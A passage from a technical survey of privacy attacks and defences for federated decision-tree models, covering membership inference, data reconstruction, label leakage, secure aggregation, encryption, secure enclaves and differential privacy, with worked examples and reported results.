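Suppose ages run from 30 to 89 and blood pressures from 100 to 179, as before. The first tree shows that F is 60 or over and has a blood pressure below 127.5. A second tree, trained on a bootstrap sample that contains B, D, E and G once and F and H twice, tests whether age is below 68.5 and then whether blood pressure is below 152.5. F is below both thresholds, so the two trees together narrow F's age to between 60 and 68.5 and F's blood pressure to between 100 and 127.5.

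F's age is 2.5 years from the nearer end of its range and 6 years from the farther end. F's blood pressure is 2.5 points from the nearer end of its range and 25 points from the farther end. A new patient aged 68 with a blood pressure of 127 would reach the same leaves, but would be only 0.5 from the nearer end on both features.

Small distances alone do not establish whether someone is a member, since some members also have close neighbours. The attacker therefore trains a second model on the distances of people whose membership is known. A federated client could use its own training patients as known members and patients it held out of training as known non-members.

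Akbarian and Aminifar tested the attack on a forest that predicts survival from colorectal cancer. The data were 31,916 patient records, each with 25 features, from hospital cancer registries in São Paulo. The attack used only the four numeric features: the patient's age and the days between consultation, diagnosis and treatment. The researchers kept a quarter of the records out of training to serve as non-members. They trained the second model on about 5,600 members and as many non-members, then tested it on the rest of a balanced pool.

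Without bootstrapping, the attack correctly classified 75.5% of people as members or non-members. It identified 86.2% of members (the true positive rate) but also wrongly flagged 35.1% of non-members (the false positive rate).

Bootstrapping made the attack less accurate, especially when each tree's sample was small. A tree whose sample left out a patient may place a threshold right next to that patient's value. Because the attack keeps the tightest range across all trees, one such tree is enough to make a member look like a non-member. Deeper trees and larger forests made members easier to tell apart from non-members.

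Akbarian and Aminifar trained their forest centrally and simulated the federated client by letting the attacker know some of the members. Those known members had shaped the same trees as the people under attack. In a forest made by concatenating hospitals' trees, each hospital's patients shape only that hospital's trees and are non-members for the rest. An attacking hospital would therefore have to learn the pattern that distinguishes members on its own trees and apply it to another hospital's. They did not test whether the pattern carries over.

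### Why average accuracy misleads

Half the people in the registry test were members. Outside a test, the share is usually much smaller. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. At the rates above, the attack flags 86 of those 100 but also about 3,475 of the other 9,900, so only 2.4% of the people it flags are members.

Akbarian and Aminifar welcomed the high true positive rate because it means the attack misses few of the records used in training. This is useful to a hospital checking its own model for leaks, but an employer who wants to know about one applicant learns almost nothing, because about 98 of every 100 flags are wrong.

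A dangerous attack can also have an average accuracy close to chance. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about whether a user's record was used for a known 0.1% of users, and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. The first completely exposes that 0.1% and the second is practically useless, yet both have an average accuracy of 50.05%.

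Carlini and colleagues examined a simple attack on an image-recognition network. The attack flags an image as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is low. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members. It was always right on the 1% it rated least likely to be members, so an attacker could use it to reliably identify only non-members.

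They therefore recommend fixing a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the share of members the attack finds at that rate. Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. It has the same weakness as accuracy because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones too high to be useful.

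### Stronger attacks on boosted trees

To keep false positives rare, an attack must distinguish people like F from people like A. LiRA, an attack by Carlini and colleagues, does this by training many models on random samples from the same population, some with the target's record and some without. It measures each model's loss on that record and fits one bell curve to the losses from models trained with the record and another to the losses from models trained without it. It then checks which curve better fits the output of the model under attack. The two curves would be far apart for F and nearly identical for A.

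*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced RMIA, which also compares the target with other people from the population, so that a record is not mistaken for a member just because it is easy to predict. On boosted trees, RMIA found about ten times as many members as other attacks when no false positives were allowed. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combined the two ideas in an attack called PL-MIA, which considers both how many comparisons the target wins and by how much.

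Niu and colleagues tested all three attacks on ensembles of 250 boosted trees trained on the shopping dataset Purchase-100. The attacker could query the model but not inspect it, and could train similar models on data from the same population. A federated client is in a similar position, since it knows the training settings and has its own records.

| Tree depth | Attack | AUC | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.01% |
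|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | LiRA | 93.8% | 1.3% |
| 3 | RMIA | 94.2% | 4.7% |
| 3 | PL-MIA | 94.4% | 6.2% |
| 5 | LiRA | 98.5% | 3.9% |
| 5 | RMIA | 98.6% | 19.7% |
| 5 | PL-MIA | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 7 | LiRA | 98.9% | 3.8% |
| 7 | RMIA | 99.0% | 23.1% |
| 7 | PL-MIA | 99.1% | 31.3% |

At depth 7, PL-MIA and LiRA have almost identical AUCs, but PL-MIA found eight times as many members. At the same rates, it would flag 31 of the 100 members and about one non-member among the 10,000 people from before, so an employer could rely on its flags.

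Purchase-100 is an unusually easy target, however. Truex and colleagues found that attacks on decision trees became more accurate as the number of classes grew, from 82% with 10 shopping profiles to 96% with 100. More classes divide the data into smaller regions, so each record has more influence on the boundaries. Accuracy was 60% on Adult, which has only two classes, as do many medical models.

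Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, ran LiRA on decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models. They used six datasets, most of them medical, and tested about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. For each combination, they calculated how likely random guessing was to identify as many training records with as few false positives. The result was statistically significant in only 451 combinations at the looser of two low false positive rates, and in 97 at the stricter one.

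Small datasets are part of the reason. If half the records are members, random guessing has a one in eight chance of matching an attack whose three most confident picks are all correct. Several of the datasets had fewer than 2,000 records, which makes it hard to prove that an attack works at very low false positive rates. When Preen and Smith instead compared the records LiRA ranked highest with those it ranked lowest, the difference was almost always significant. The models leaked information about membership, but the tests rarely showed that an attacker could identify someone with confidence.

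### Attacks on federated boosted trees

Truex and colleagues warned in 2018 of "insider" attacks, in which one participant in federated learning tries to learn whether particular records were in another's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Federated Horizontal Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, Meerhof's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Twente, tested two attacks on FederBoost, both using extra information from the training process. One of them improved the accuracy of membership inference under certain conditions, and Meerhof concluded that sharing gradients and Hessians is dangerous. The horizontal setting was realistic, since the Dutch health institute RIVM was considering federated learning for hospitals that record the same features (Meerhof's summary, *Master Thesis*).

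Such sums could help show whether F's record was used. If the total H for patients aged 60 to 69 is zero, F cannot have been in the training data. If the total corresponds to a single patient, and the matching G shows that this patient had no stroke, F becomes a plausible candidate. Secure aggregation hides which hospital contributed the patient, but the coordinating client still sees these totals. FederBoost does not claim to protect the finished model either, and Tian and colleagues explicitly left leaks from it out of their security analysis.

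*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, August 2026) seems more reassuring at first. Gul and Homayounvala trained XGBoost models for three simulated banks, each with about 2,667 card transactions, and combined them into one ensemble. To encourage memorisation, they trained 500 trees per bank with a maximum depth of 20 and no regularisation. The attacker used TreeSHAP explanations rather than the trees themselves. These explanations list how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and a bank might give them to an auditor. To simulate the worst case, they trained the attack on explanations for records they already knew to be in or out of the training data.

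The attack was right 61.67% of the time on a centrally trained model and 51.58% of the time on the federated one. With 1,200 test records, half of them used in training, guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%. The federated result therefore gives no clear sign of a leak, although Gul and Homayounvala describe it as residual leakage. The result also comes from a single run, and they do not report how many training records the attack identified at a low false positive rate.

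Federation also can't explain the whole drop, because the central model had different settings from the federated one, with a maximum depth of at most 8 and no more than 400 trees. Combining the banks' models probably did help, since each transaction had influenced only one of the three. But this protects people only from someone who sees the combined explanations. A server or client that receives each bank's trees separately could calculate the explanations for one bank at a time, without the other two banks' trees weakening the signal.

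## Encryption, secure aggregation and secure hardware

Many of the attacks described so far depend on someone reading what the clients send during training. Cryptographers have tried to prevent this since at least 2000, when Lindell and Pinkas published a protocol that let two data holders train a decision tree together without showing each other their records. In 2021, Chatel and colleagues surveyed what later systems still leaked. About ten of the cryptographic systems revealed no intermediate values such as gradient sums, and about as many kept the finished model secret. Very few did both, probably because complete secrecy takes so much computing and communication.

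### Masks that cancel in the sum

In secure aggregation, each client hides its numbers behind random masks that cancel out when the server adds up the messages. Suppose three hospitals have gradient sums (G) of 1, −0.5 and 1.5 for the same age bin, and the server needs only the total, 2. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts.

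The hospitals calculate in whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. In this example they multiply their values by 10 and wrap at 1,000, so −722 becomes 278. The secret number is 412 for hospitals 1 and 2, 87 for hospitals 1 and 3, and 650 for hospitals 2 and 3:

| Hospital | G × 10 | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | + 412 + 87 | 509 |
| 2 | −5 | − 412 + 650 | 233 |
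| 3 | 15 | − 87 − 650 | 278 |

The messages add up to 1,020, which wraps to 20 and gives the correct total of 2. A single message is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so on its own it reveals nothing about the hospital's patients.

FederBoost uses this method for every bin. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret only once, and a random number generator computes a new mask from that secret for every round. The masks have to change because if hospital 1 used the same ones twice, the server could subtract one message from the other and see how much G had changed.

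If hospital 3 loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 742 for the other two hospitals instead of 5. The original secure aggregation protocol, by Bonawitz and colleagues, lets the remaining clients remove a missing client's masks. Tian and colleagues left this step out of FederBoost because they expect large organisations to stay online throughout training.

The coordinator in FederBoost is also a client, so it can subtract its own values from every total. With three hospitals, it learns the sum for the other two. If it colludes with one of them, the two can calculate the third hospital's histogram exactly.

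Secure aggregation barely affects accuracy, and on a fast network it takes little time. Tian and colleagues trained 60 trees on two-thirds of a physics dataset of 290,000 records. This took 24 seconds with two clients and 86 seconds with eight. On a simulated slower network, with a delay of 100 milliseconds per connection, the longest run took about 52 minutes. More than half of the training time went into finding the bin edges, which clients can reuse as long as their data stay the same.

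### One histogram in NVFlare's encrypted mode

With homomorphic encryption, the server combines the encrypted forms of two numbers, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the result to get their sum. NVIDIA's first version of federated XGBoost assumed that all participants trusted one another. Xu and colleagues added encryption to protect against an honest-but-curious server. With five hospitals and the same 7,680 bins as before (256 for each of 30 features), one histogram goes through these steps:

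1. Each hospital adds up G and H for its own patients in every bin.
2. Before the histogram leaves the hospital, a plugin encrypts all the values of G together, and then all the values of H.
3. The server adds up the five encrypted lists for G and the five for H without being able to read them.
4. The server sends the two encrypted totals back to every hospital.
5. Each hospital decrypts the totals and picks the best split.

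The plugin uses the CKKS encryption scheme, which can process a whole list of numbers at once, so the exchange takes only ten encryptions and eight additions. Vertical training requires much more computation because one client has to encrypt g and h separately for every record. For 200,000 records, Xu and colleagues count 400,000 encryptions and about 12 million additions per boosting round.

They measured the cost with three clients, ten trees and three datasets. Encryption added little to the training time on the two datasets with 28 features, even though one of them had 6.2 million records. It added more on the third, which has 2,000 features and so much longer histograms, but the extra time was only about 5% of the extra time in vertical training. All the clients ran on one machine, so these results exclude the time needed to send encrypted histograms over a network. FederBoost's results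 suggest that a slow connection could add more to the training time than encryption does.

Every hospital can decrypt the total on its own, so each must hold the complete key. The same key decrypts the individual histograms, so a server that obtained it from one careless or dishonest hospital could read what all the others had sent.

The bin edges may also remain exposed. Xu and colleagues say encryption protects the gradients and histograms, but they do not mention the summaries that clients exchange beforehand to set the bins. FederBoost uses secure aggregation to hide the counts it needs for this step.

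### Why clients can still attack

Either the server or the clients have to see the totals to choose a split. With secure aggregation, the server can read them, choose the split and send the clients only the result. In NVFlare's encrypted mode, the server can add the encrypted numbers but cannot read the totals or compare gains, so every client sees the totals and the clients compare the gains themselves.

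A client can learn about individual patients at other hospitals from these totals. In the first tree, each patient contributes 0.25 to H if predictions start at 0.5. If the total H for an age bin is 0.25 higher than hospital 1's own figure, exactly one patient from another hospital is in that bin, and hospital 1 can tell from the difference in G whether that patient had a stroke.

The finished trees reveal just as much as they would without encryption, because their splits and leaf values are the same apart from tiny rounding differences. Attacks on them, such as TimberStrike, still work. Tian and colleagues say that anyone who wants to publish a model also needs differentially private training. Encryption can also make tampering harder to notice, because the server cannot read the messages.

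Clients that send whole trees cannot use secure aggregation in this way, but they can encrypt the trees. Chatel and colleagues describe a system in which the server computes encrypted predictions from the encrypted trees. This hides the trees from the server, but the combined model was less accurate.

### When the grouping of records reveals the outcomes

In vertical training, information can leak even when the encryption works. Suppose a hospital knows the ages and outcomes of the eight patients from the earlier example, and a clinic knows their blood pressures. The hospital does not want the clinic to learn who had a stroke.

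In SecureBoost, a widely used algorithm for this setting, the hospital encrypts each patient's g and h and sends them to the clinic. The clinic adds up the encrypted values in each of its blood pressure bins and returns the encrypted sums, which the hospital decrypts to choose a split. The encryption has to be randomized so that the same number looks different each time it is encrypted. Otherwise the clinic could separate the patients by outcome in the first tree, where g has only two possible values.

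However, the clinic also has to know which patients are in the node it is helping to split. After the hospital splits the patients at age 60, the clinic receives a list of E, F, G and H. It then separates F from the others by blood pressure, so it knows that E, G and H are in the same leaf. If E once mentioned having had a stroke, the clinic can guess that G and H had one too, and would be right about both.

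Kang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning*, turned this idea into an attack. For each pair of records, the attacker calculates the share of trees in which both reach the same leaf, then clusters the records by this similarity. The attacker needs to know the outcome of one record in each cluster and assigns it to the rest. In a test on an artificial dataset, with equal numbers of records from two classes, the attack inferred up to 84% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

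Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, needed no known outcomes at all. Their attack, ID2Graph, links records that share a leaf and searches for tightly connected groups. It then clusters the records using both these groups and the attacker's own features. Takahashi and colleagues scored the clusters from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they match the true classes perfectly. They tested models of five trees on nine datasets and gave the attacker half the features. These are the results for four of the datasets:

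| Dataset | Attacker's own features only | ID2Graph on a random forest | ID2Graph on XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Phishing | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Drive | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Fmnist (images) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The attack did better than clustering on the attacker's own features for all nine datasets, though the improvement varied widely. A score of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of the outcomes were correct. The attacker learns only which records belong together, so they still have to find out which cluster contains the people with the disease.

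The simplest fix is for the hospital to train the first few trees alone, because these separate the classes most clearly. In Kang and colleagues' test, training ten trees this way reduced the leakage by 25.1% and the model's performance by 1.6%. If the leakage started at 84%, about 59% of the outcomes could still be inferred if the reduction is in percentage points, or 63% if it is relative to the starting value. FATE has included this option since version 1.11.2. Kang and colleagues also suggest that the hospital finish a branch alone once nearly all the patients in it have the same outcome.

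Takahashi and colleagues propose a similar limit, ID-LMID, on how much a patient's presence in a node can reveal about the outcome. The hospital rejects any split by the clinic that exceeds the limit, and it does not send the clinic any list of patients that would exceed it.

Another fix, Grafting-LDP, first trains on outcomes that the hospital has randomly altered. The hospital then uses the true outcomes and its own features to replace branches that the altered outcomes spoiled. This works for random forests but not for boosted trees, where repairing one tree would change the errors that the next tree was supposed to correct.

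Horizontal clients do not face this particular attack when they exchange only histograms, because they have no patients in common and send no lists of records.

### Hiding the tree as well

Secure multiparty computation can hide both the grouping of records and the finished tree. It lets several participants calculate a result together while each keeps its input secret. A common method splits every number into random shares. If numbers wrap around to 0 at 1,000, three participants could hold the number 3 as 250, 415 and 338. Each share looks random, but the three add up to 1,003, which wraps to 3. To add two hidden numbers, each participant adds its own shares of them. Multiplying or comparing hidden numbers requires the participants to exchange messages, and choosing a split takes many comparisons.

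Wu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models*, reduced this communication with a system called Pivot, which uses homomorphic encryption for the sums and secret shares for everything else. Each client holds only part of the key, and decryption requires every part, so no single client can leak the whole key.

Pivot hides the grouping by encrypting it. Suppose the clinic is considering the test "blood pressure below 127.5" for the node that contains the four older patients. It has an encrypted list with a 1 for every patient in the node and a 0 for everyone else. Only A and F have a blood pressure below 127.5, so the clinic adds their two entries. F is in the node and A is not, so the result is an encrypted 1. A second encrypted list marks the patients in the node who had a stroke, and adding the same two entries there gives an encrypted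 0. The clients turn such counts into shares and find the best split without anyone learning the counts or who is in the node.

Pivot's basic version also reveals information, because everyone can read the finished tree. The hospital knows that E, F, G and H are over 60 and that only F had no stroke. If the tree predicts no stroke for older patients with a blood pressure below 127.5 and a stroke for the rest, the hospital can infer that F's blood pressure is probably below 127.5 and the others' is probably above it.

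The enhanced version therefore also hides the thresholds and the predictions stored in the leaves. The clients still see which feature each node tests. They can hide that too, but training becomes slower and the tree harder to interpret. All the clients have to work together to compute a prediction for a new patient, and only the result becomes visible. Someone who can request many predictions could still attempt membership inference.

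Pivot was almost as accurate as unprotected training but much slower. Without protection, training a single tree took less than a minute in all of Wu and colleagues' tests. According to Tian and colleagues, Pivot needed about ten hours to train 32 trees on 50,000 records, or nearly 20 minutes per tree. This is an underestimate, because Wu and colleagues could not measure the time for a preparatory phase. Hiding the tree slows training further. With 200,000 records, the basic version was 37.5 times as fast as a system that used only shares, while the enhanced version, which hides the tree, was 1.8 times as fast. The enhanced version therefore took about 21 times as long as the basic one.

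For horizontal training, Abspoel and colleagues designed a protocol for three participants that can also keep the finished model hidden. The protocol took about 28 hours to train 200 trees on 8,192 records with 11 features. FederBoost completed a task of the same size in 22 seconds, but it hides much less. The two systems also ran on different computers, though that could explain only a small part of the difference in time.

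### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area in a computer where the processor works on data that the computer's operator cannot read. The data stay encrypted in memory, and only the processor can decrypt them. Before sending any records, a hospital can check remotely that the enclave is running the agreed program. The hospitals could then encrypt their records and have one enclave train a model on all of them as if they were one table.

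Secure hardware is much faster than multiparty computation because the processor works on unencrypted data. Chatel and colleagues report that XGBoost took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with this protection as without it. But participants have to trust the processor's manufacturer. They also need access to suitable hardware, which Li and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, which are indirect traces in the processor's behavior, such as which parts of the program it runs. The operator can observe these traces even though it cannot read the data. Decision trees are particularly vulnerable because they send each record left or right depending on its values, so the traces can reveal the path a record takes.

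In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) showed that an operator who can also request predictions can use side channels to reconstruct entire trees. They demonstrated this on Intel and AMD enclaves and found vulnerable code in three decision-tree libraries, although the risk depended on how the software had been compiled. The attack assumes control of the computer's system software, which the operator of a federated server would have and which enclaves are meant to protect against.

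The attack recovers the tests in the tree and its predictions, but not the class counts or Hessian sums that some reconstruction attacks need, because prediction does not use them. In an ensemble, the operator sees only the combined prediction and would have to estimate the individual leaf values. Sander and colleagues attacked only finished models, but training also sends records left or right, so it could leak in a similar way.

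One countermeasure is to write the program so that it performs the same steps for every record. Researchers have adapted XGBoost for enclaves in this way. Manufacturers could also change their processors to leave fewer traces. Both approaches slow the computation.

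## Differential privacy for shared trees

Differential privacy makes the thresholds and counts in the finished trees approximate, whereas encryption leaves them exact. The training method adds randomness to whatever it takes from the records, so a tree trained with a particular patient's record looks much like one trained without it. This protects the patient from everyone who sees the tree, including other clients and outsiders. The randomness also makes the model less accurate, especially when there are few records.

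### What the guarantee promises

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the training method. In the definition that Gorgé and colleagues use, M satisfies ε-differential privacy if the following holds for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The privacy budget ε limits how much anyone can learn about whether one person's record was used. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 1% chance that F was among the hospital's patients. Seeing the trees can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, which puts a ceiling on the neighbour's new estimate:

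| ε | e^ε | Ceiling when starting from 1% | Ceiling when starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 25 | 72 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A budget of 25 therefore promises practically nothing, although a method can leak less than its guarantee allows.

The standard method for counts is to add Laplace noise. Noise with scale b has an average size of b, and larger values are exponentially rarer. In a tree with the single test "age below 50", the right leaf contains three patients who had no stroke (C, D and F), or two if F is left out. If b is 1/ε, the chance of publishing a value near y is proportional to e^(−ε|y − 3|) with F and to e^(−ε|y − 2|) without F. The two distances differ by at most 1, so the two chances differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

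### Dividing the budget among the trees

A forest counts F again in every tree, and each tree gives the neighbour another chance to adjust the estimate, so the trees' budgets add up. Within one tree, F reaches only one leaf, so every leaf can use that tree's full budget. In the forests that Gorgé and colleagues attacked, every tree trains on all the records, so each of T trees gets a budget of ε/T and each count gets noise with a scale of T/ε.

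With ε = 5 and 10 trees, the noise scale is 2. A tree of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves, so 100 records average about three per leaf, split between two classes. A typical class count in a leaf is then 1 or 2, about the same size as the noise. The noise scale rises to 10 at ε = 1 and to 100 at ε = 0.1, where it equals the number of records in the dataset.

The hospital could instead give each tree a separate tenth of the records. Each patient would then appear in only one tree, so every tree could use the full budget of 5, and the noise scale would fall to 0.2. But the average leaf would contain only 0.3 records, so the noise would be just as large relative to the counts.

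The scale of the noise does not depend on the number of records, so a hospital with 100 times as many patients can add the same noise and lose far less accuracy.

### Why the splits matter too

Adding noise to the counts is not enough if the splits are chosen from the data. The eight patients' tree contains the test "blood pressure below 127.5" only because of F, so the test suggests that someone like F was in the data, however noisy the counts are. The training method must either use part of the privacy budget to choose splits or draw them at random without looking at the records, which uses none of it.

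*Federated Boosted Decision Trees with Differential Privacy* (Maddock, Cormode and colleagues, 2022) compares how well three methods of choosing splits work for boosted trees. The first chooses every split from noisy histograms. The second draws one threshold per feature at random, then uses noisy sums to choose among the features. The third draws both the feature and the threshold at random, so it needs noise only for the gradient and Hessian sums in the leaves.

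With T trees, m features and depth d, methods that use the data to choose splits need T × m × d noisy releases, while random splits need only T. Maddock and colleagues used Gaussian noise and a slightly weaker privacy guarantee, which can fail with a small probability. In return, the noise in each release grows only with the square root of the number of releases. The Adult dataset has 14 features, so 25 trees of depth 4 with data-dependent splits need 1,400 releases, while 300 random trees need 300. The smaller ensemble therefore needs about 2.2 times as much noise in each release.

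The table shows their results at ε = 0.5 as AUC, which measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Random splits performed best with about 300 trees, while the other methods peaked at 25 to 50.

| Dataset | Histogram splits, 25 trees | Partly random splits, 25 trees | Random splits, 300 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.872 |
| Bank marketing | 0.756 | 0.800 | 0.849 |
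| Credit 1 | 0.752 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Credit 2 | 0.658 | 0.688 | 0.734 |
| Nomao | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.888 |

Maddock and colleagues concluded that the privacy budget is better used on leaf values than on splits. Random splits also defeat attacks that use the position of a threshold, because a random threshold is not halfway between two patients' values.

Using a little of the privacy budget to choose the candidate thresholds can still help. Evenly spaced thresholds work badly for skewed features such as income, because most people end up in a few bins. Maddock and colleagues therefore used noisy Hessian sums during the first five trees to merge nearly empty bins and split full ones. With 100 trees and ε = 1, this raised the AUC on Credit 1 from 0.782 to 0.846. It made almost no difference on Adult, where the features are less skewed.

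Large boosted ensembles take many rounds of communication. Maddock and colleagues reduced the number by updating the gradients only after every 20 trees, so 200 trees took ten updates. At ε = 0.1, this also improved the AUC on the Adult dataset from 0.837 to 0.860. The noise at this ε is so large that each new tree partly corrects the previous tree's noise rather than real errors. Averaging several trees before each update reduces that noise.

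In *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had each client choose data-dependent splits partly at random before sending whole trees to the server. The probability of choosing a split is proportional to e^(ε · gain / 2Δ), where Δ is the most that one record can change the gain. In a test with 20 clients and 19,735 readings of household energy use, the squared error at ε = 0.01 was only 1.18% higher than without differential privacy.

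The small loss of accuracy is not very impressive, because the splits are almost random at ε = 0.01. Even a split whose gain is ten times Δ is only 5% more likely to be chosen than a useless one. The published algorithm shows no noise on the leaf values, which would explain why the trees still predict well. It also takes its candidate thresholds from the client's own data. If only one reading has a value of 71.3, the threshold 71.3 can appear only when that reading is in the data, which breaks the guarantee for any ε. Oliveira and colleagues did not test an attack.

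### Who adds the noise

If everyone trusts the server, it can sum the clients' exact histograms, add noise once and send out the result. This protects patients from other clients and outsiders but not from the server.

When hospitals send whole trees, they do not need to trust the server, because each can add noise to its own leaf counts before sending them. Hospitals that treat different people can each use the full privacy budget, because no patient appears in more than one hospital's trees. If someone is treated at two hospitals, the budgets add up for that person. But each hospital has to hide its patients among its own records alone, which is hard for a hospital with few records.

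Histograms let the hospitals split the noise among themselves. If the total needs Gaussian noise with a variance of 12, each of three hospitals can add noise with a variance of 4. Each message alone contains too little noise, so the hospitals also need secure aggregation to hide it from the server. Maddock and colleagues mention this option and another, in which a small group of honest-but-curious servers generates the noise jointly.

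Shared noise gives less protection against a participant who knows part of it. Hospital 1 can subtract its own noise from the total, which leaves a variance of 8. If it colludes with hospital 2, the variance falls to 4. The hospitals can compensate by each adding more noise than their share.

Without secure aggregation, each hospital has to add noise with the full variance of 12. The total noise then has a variance of 36, so it is about 1.7 times as large as necessary. With 100 clients it would be ten times as large as necessary. Maddock and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of earlier federated methods to noise that participants added separately in this way.

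### Reconstructing records through the noise

Gorgé and colleagues adapted DRAFT, the reconstruction attack on random forests, to forests with random splits and noisy counts. Their solver treats the true count in each leaf as another unknown and searches for a dataset that fits all the trees and makes the noise most probable. Since large noise is exponentially rarer than small noise, the best dataset is roughly the one that needs the least total noise.

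The eight patients show how this works. For the test "age below 50", the true counts are two without a stroke and none with one on the left, and three of each on the right. Suppose the noise turns these into 2 and −1 on the left, and 3 and 4 on the right. An attacker who knows that there were eight patients can rule out the −1, but three sets of counts fit equally well:

| Left, no stroke | Left, stroke | Right, no stroke | Right, stroke | Total noise |
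|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If a second tree shows five patients without a stroke and three with one, only the first row agrees with it. The other two rows would require more noise in the second tree. Several trees together can therefore reveal counts that each tree hides on its own.

Gorgé and colleagues tested the attack on forests trained on 100 records, with up to 30 trees and two hours per run. The attacker knew the number of records and ε. These are the shares of yes-or-no features that the attack got wrong for ten trees of depth 5:

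| ε | Scale of the noise | COMPAS | Adult | Default Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Random guesses | – | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

At ε = 0.1, the attack did worse than guessing because the solver fitted its records to noise. On COMPAS, it made about a quarter fewer errors than guessing at ε = 1 and about two-thirds fewer at ε = 5.

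Keeping the number of records secret would barely help, because an attacker can estimate it by averaging the trees' noisy totals. With ten trees and ε = 5, this estimate is usually within about 16 of the true 100. Using the estimate instead of the true number raised the attack's error on COMPAS from 0.07 to 0.09 at ε = 5, and from 0.16 to 0.20 at ε = 1.

The same privacy budget can protect one forest better than another. At ε = 5, the error on COMPAS was 0.07 with 10 trees, 0.11 with 20 and 0.25 with 30. More trees normally help this kind of attacker, but here each additional tree makes every count noisier. The solver's two-hour limit may partly explain the jump at 30 trees, since the error for forests of that size was only 0.09 at ε = 10. A faster solver might recover more from the larger forests.

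In their summary, Gorgé and colleagues say that the only forests that fully resisted the attack were those that predicted no better than a model that always gives the same answer. Their detailed results include a few exceptions, which were forests of either one tree or 20 to 30 trees. They also measured accuracy on the training records, which rewards a forest for memorising them. Vidal and Ferry repeat the conclusion in their survey, but both worked on the attack, so this is not independent confirmation.

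### TimberStrike on noisy histograms

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested their attack on boosted trees against FedTree, which offers differential privacy as an option. FedTree's version was complete only for vertical training, so they extended it to horizontal training themselves. It limits each gradient to a maximum size R and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2R/ε to every entry of a histogram, where ε is the budget for that histogram. They used 100 trees and the Pima diabetes data, and averaged the results over depths from 3 to 8:

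| Total ε | ε per histogram | Model's AUC | Values recovered, first tree only | Values recovered, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0.810 | 65.54% | 72.78% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.781 | 60.65% | 70.52% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.650 | 59.97% | 61.59% |
| 25 | 0.125 | 0.605 | 60.26% | 54.43% |

At a total ε of 25, the later trees made the attack worse, as they had in Flower's two modes without noise. The model's AUC also fell from 0.810 to 0.605. Because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, this drop removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over chance.

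Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that differential privacy alone is insufficient, because their attack still recovered more than half the values under the strongest noise. But many of those values may not have come from the trees. If R is 1, the noise at the strongest setting has a scale of 16. A patient adds only 0.25 to H in the first tree, so noise of 16 changes the apparent number of patients by 64. An attacker can hardly count the patients in a small leaf with that much noise, so most of the remaining score probably comes from guesses and favourable pairing.

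They also describe the budget per histogram as the one that matters for each update. But an attacker who keeps all 100 trees can combine them, so the relevant budget is the total. That total may be higher than 25, because FedTree's formula divides the total budget by twice the number of trees but not by the number of features or levels. By Maddock and colleagues' count, a patient's data enter one histogram per feature at every level of every tree. If each histogram has a budget of 0.125, the total for 100 trees of depth 3 on eight features is 300.

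Shallow and deep trees also gave different results, which the averages don't show. At a total ε of 200, the AUC of trees of depth 3 barely changed (0.811, against 0.810 without noise), while the attack's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 67.5%. At depth 8, the AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.751, and the attack's accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

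### Membership inference under noise

The guarantee applies most directly to membership inference, since it compares training with and without one record. In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) tested this guarantee with LiRA, which compares a model with others trained with and without the target record. Their forests used random splits and published only the majority class of each leaf, which uses less of the privacy budget than publishing full counts. They trained 10 to 1,000 trees at budgets from 0.001 to 1.

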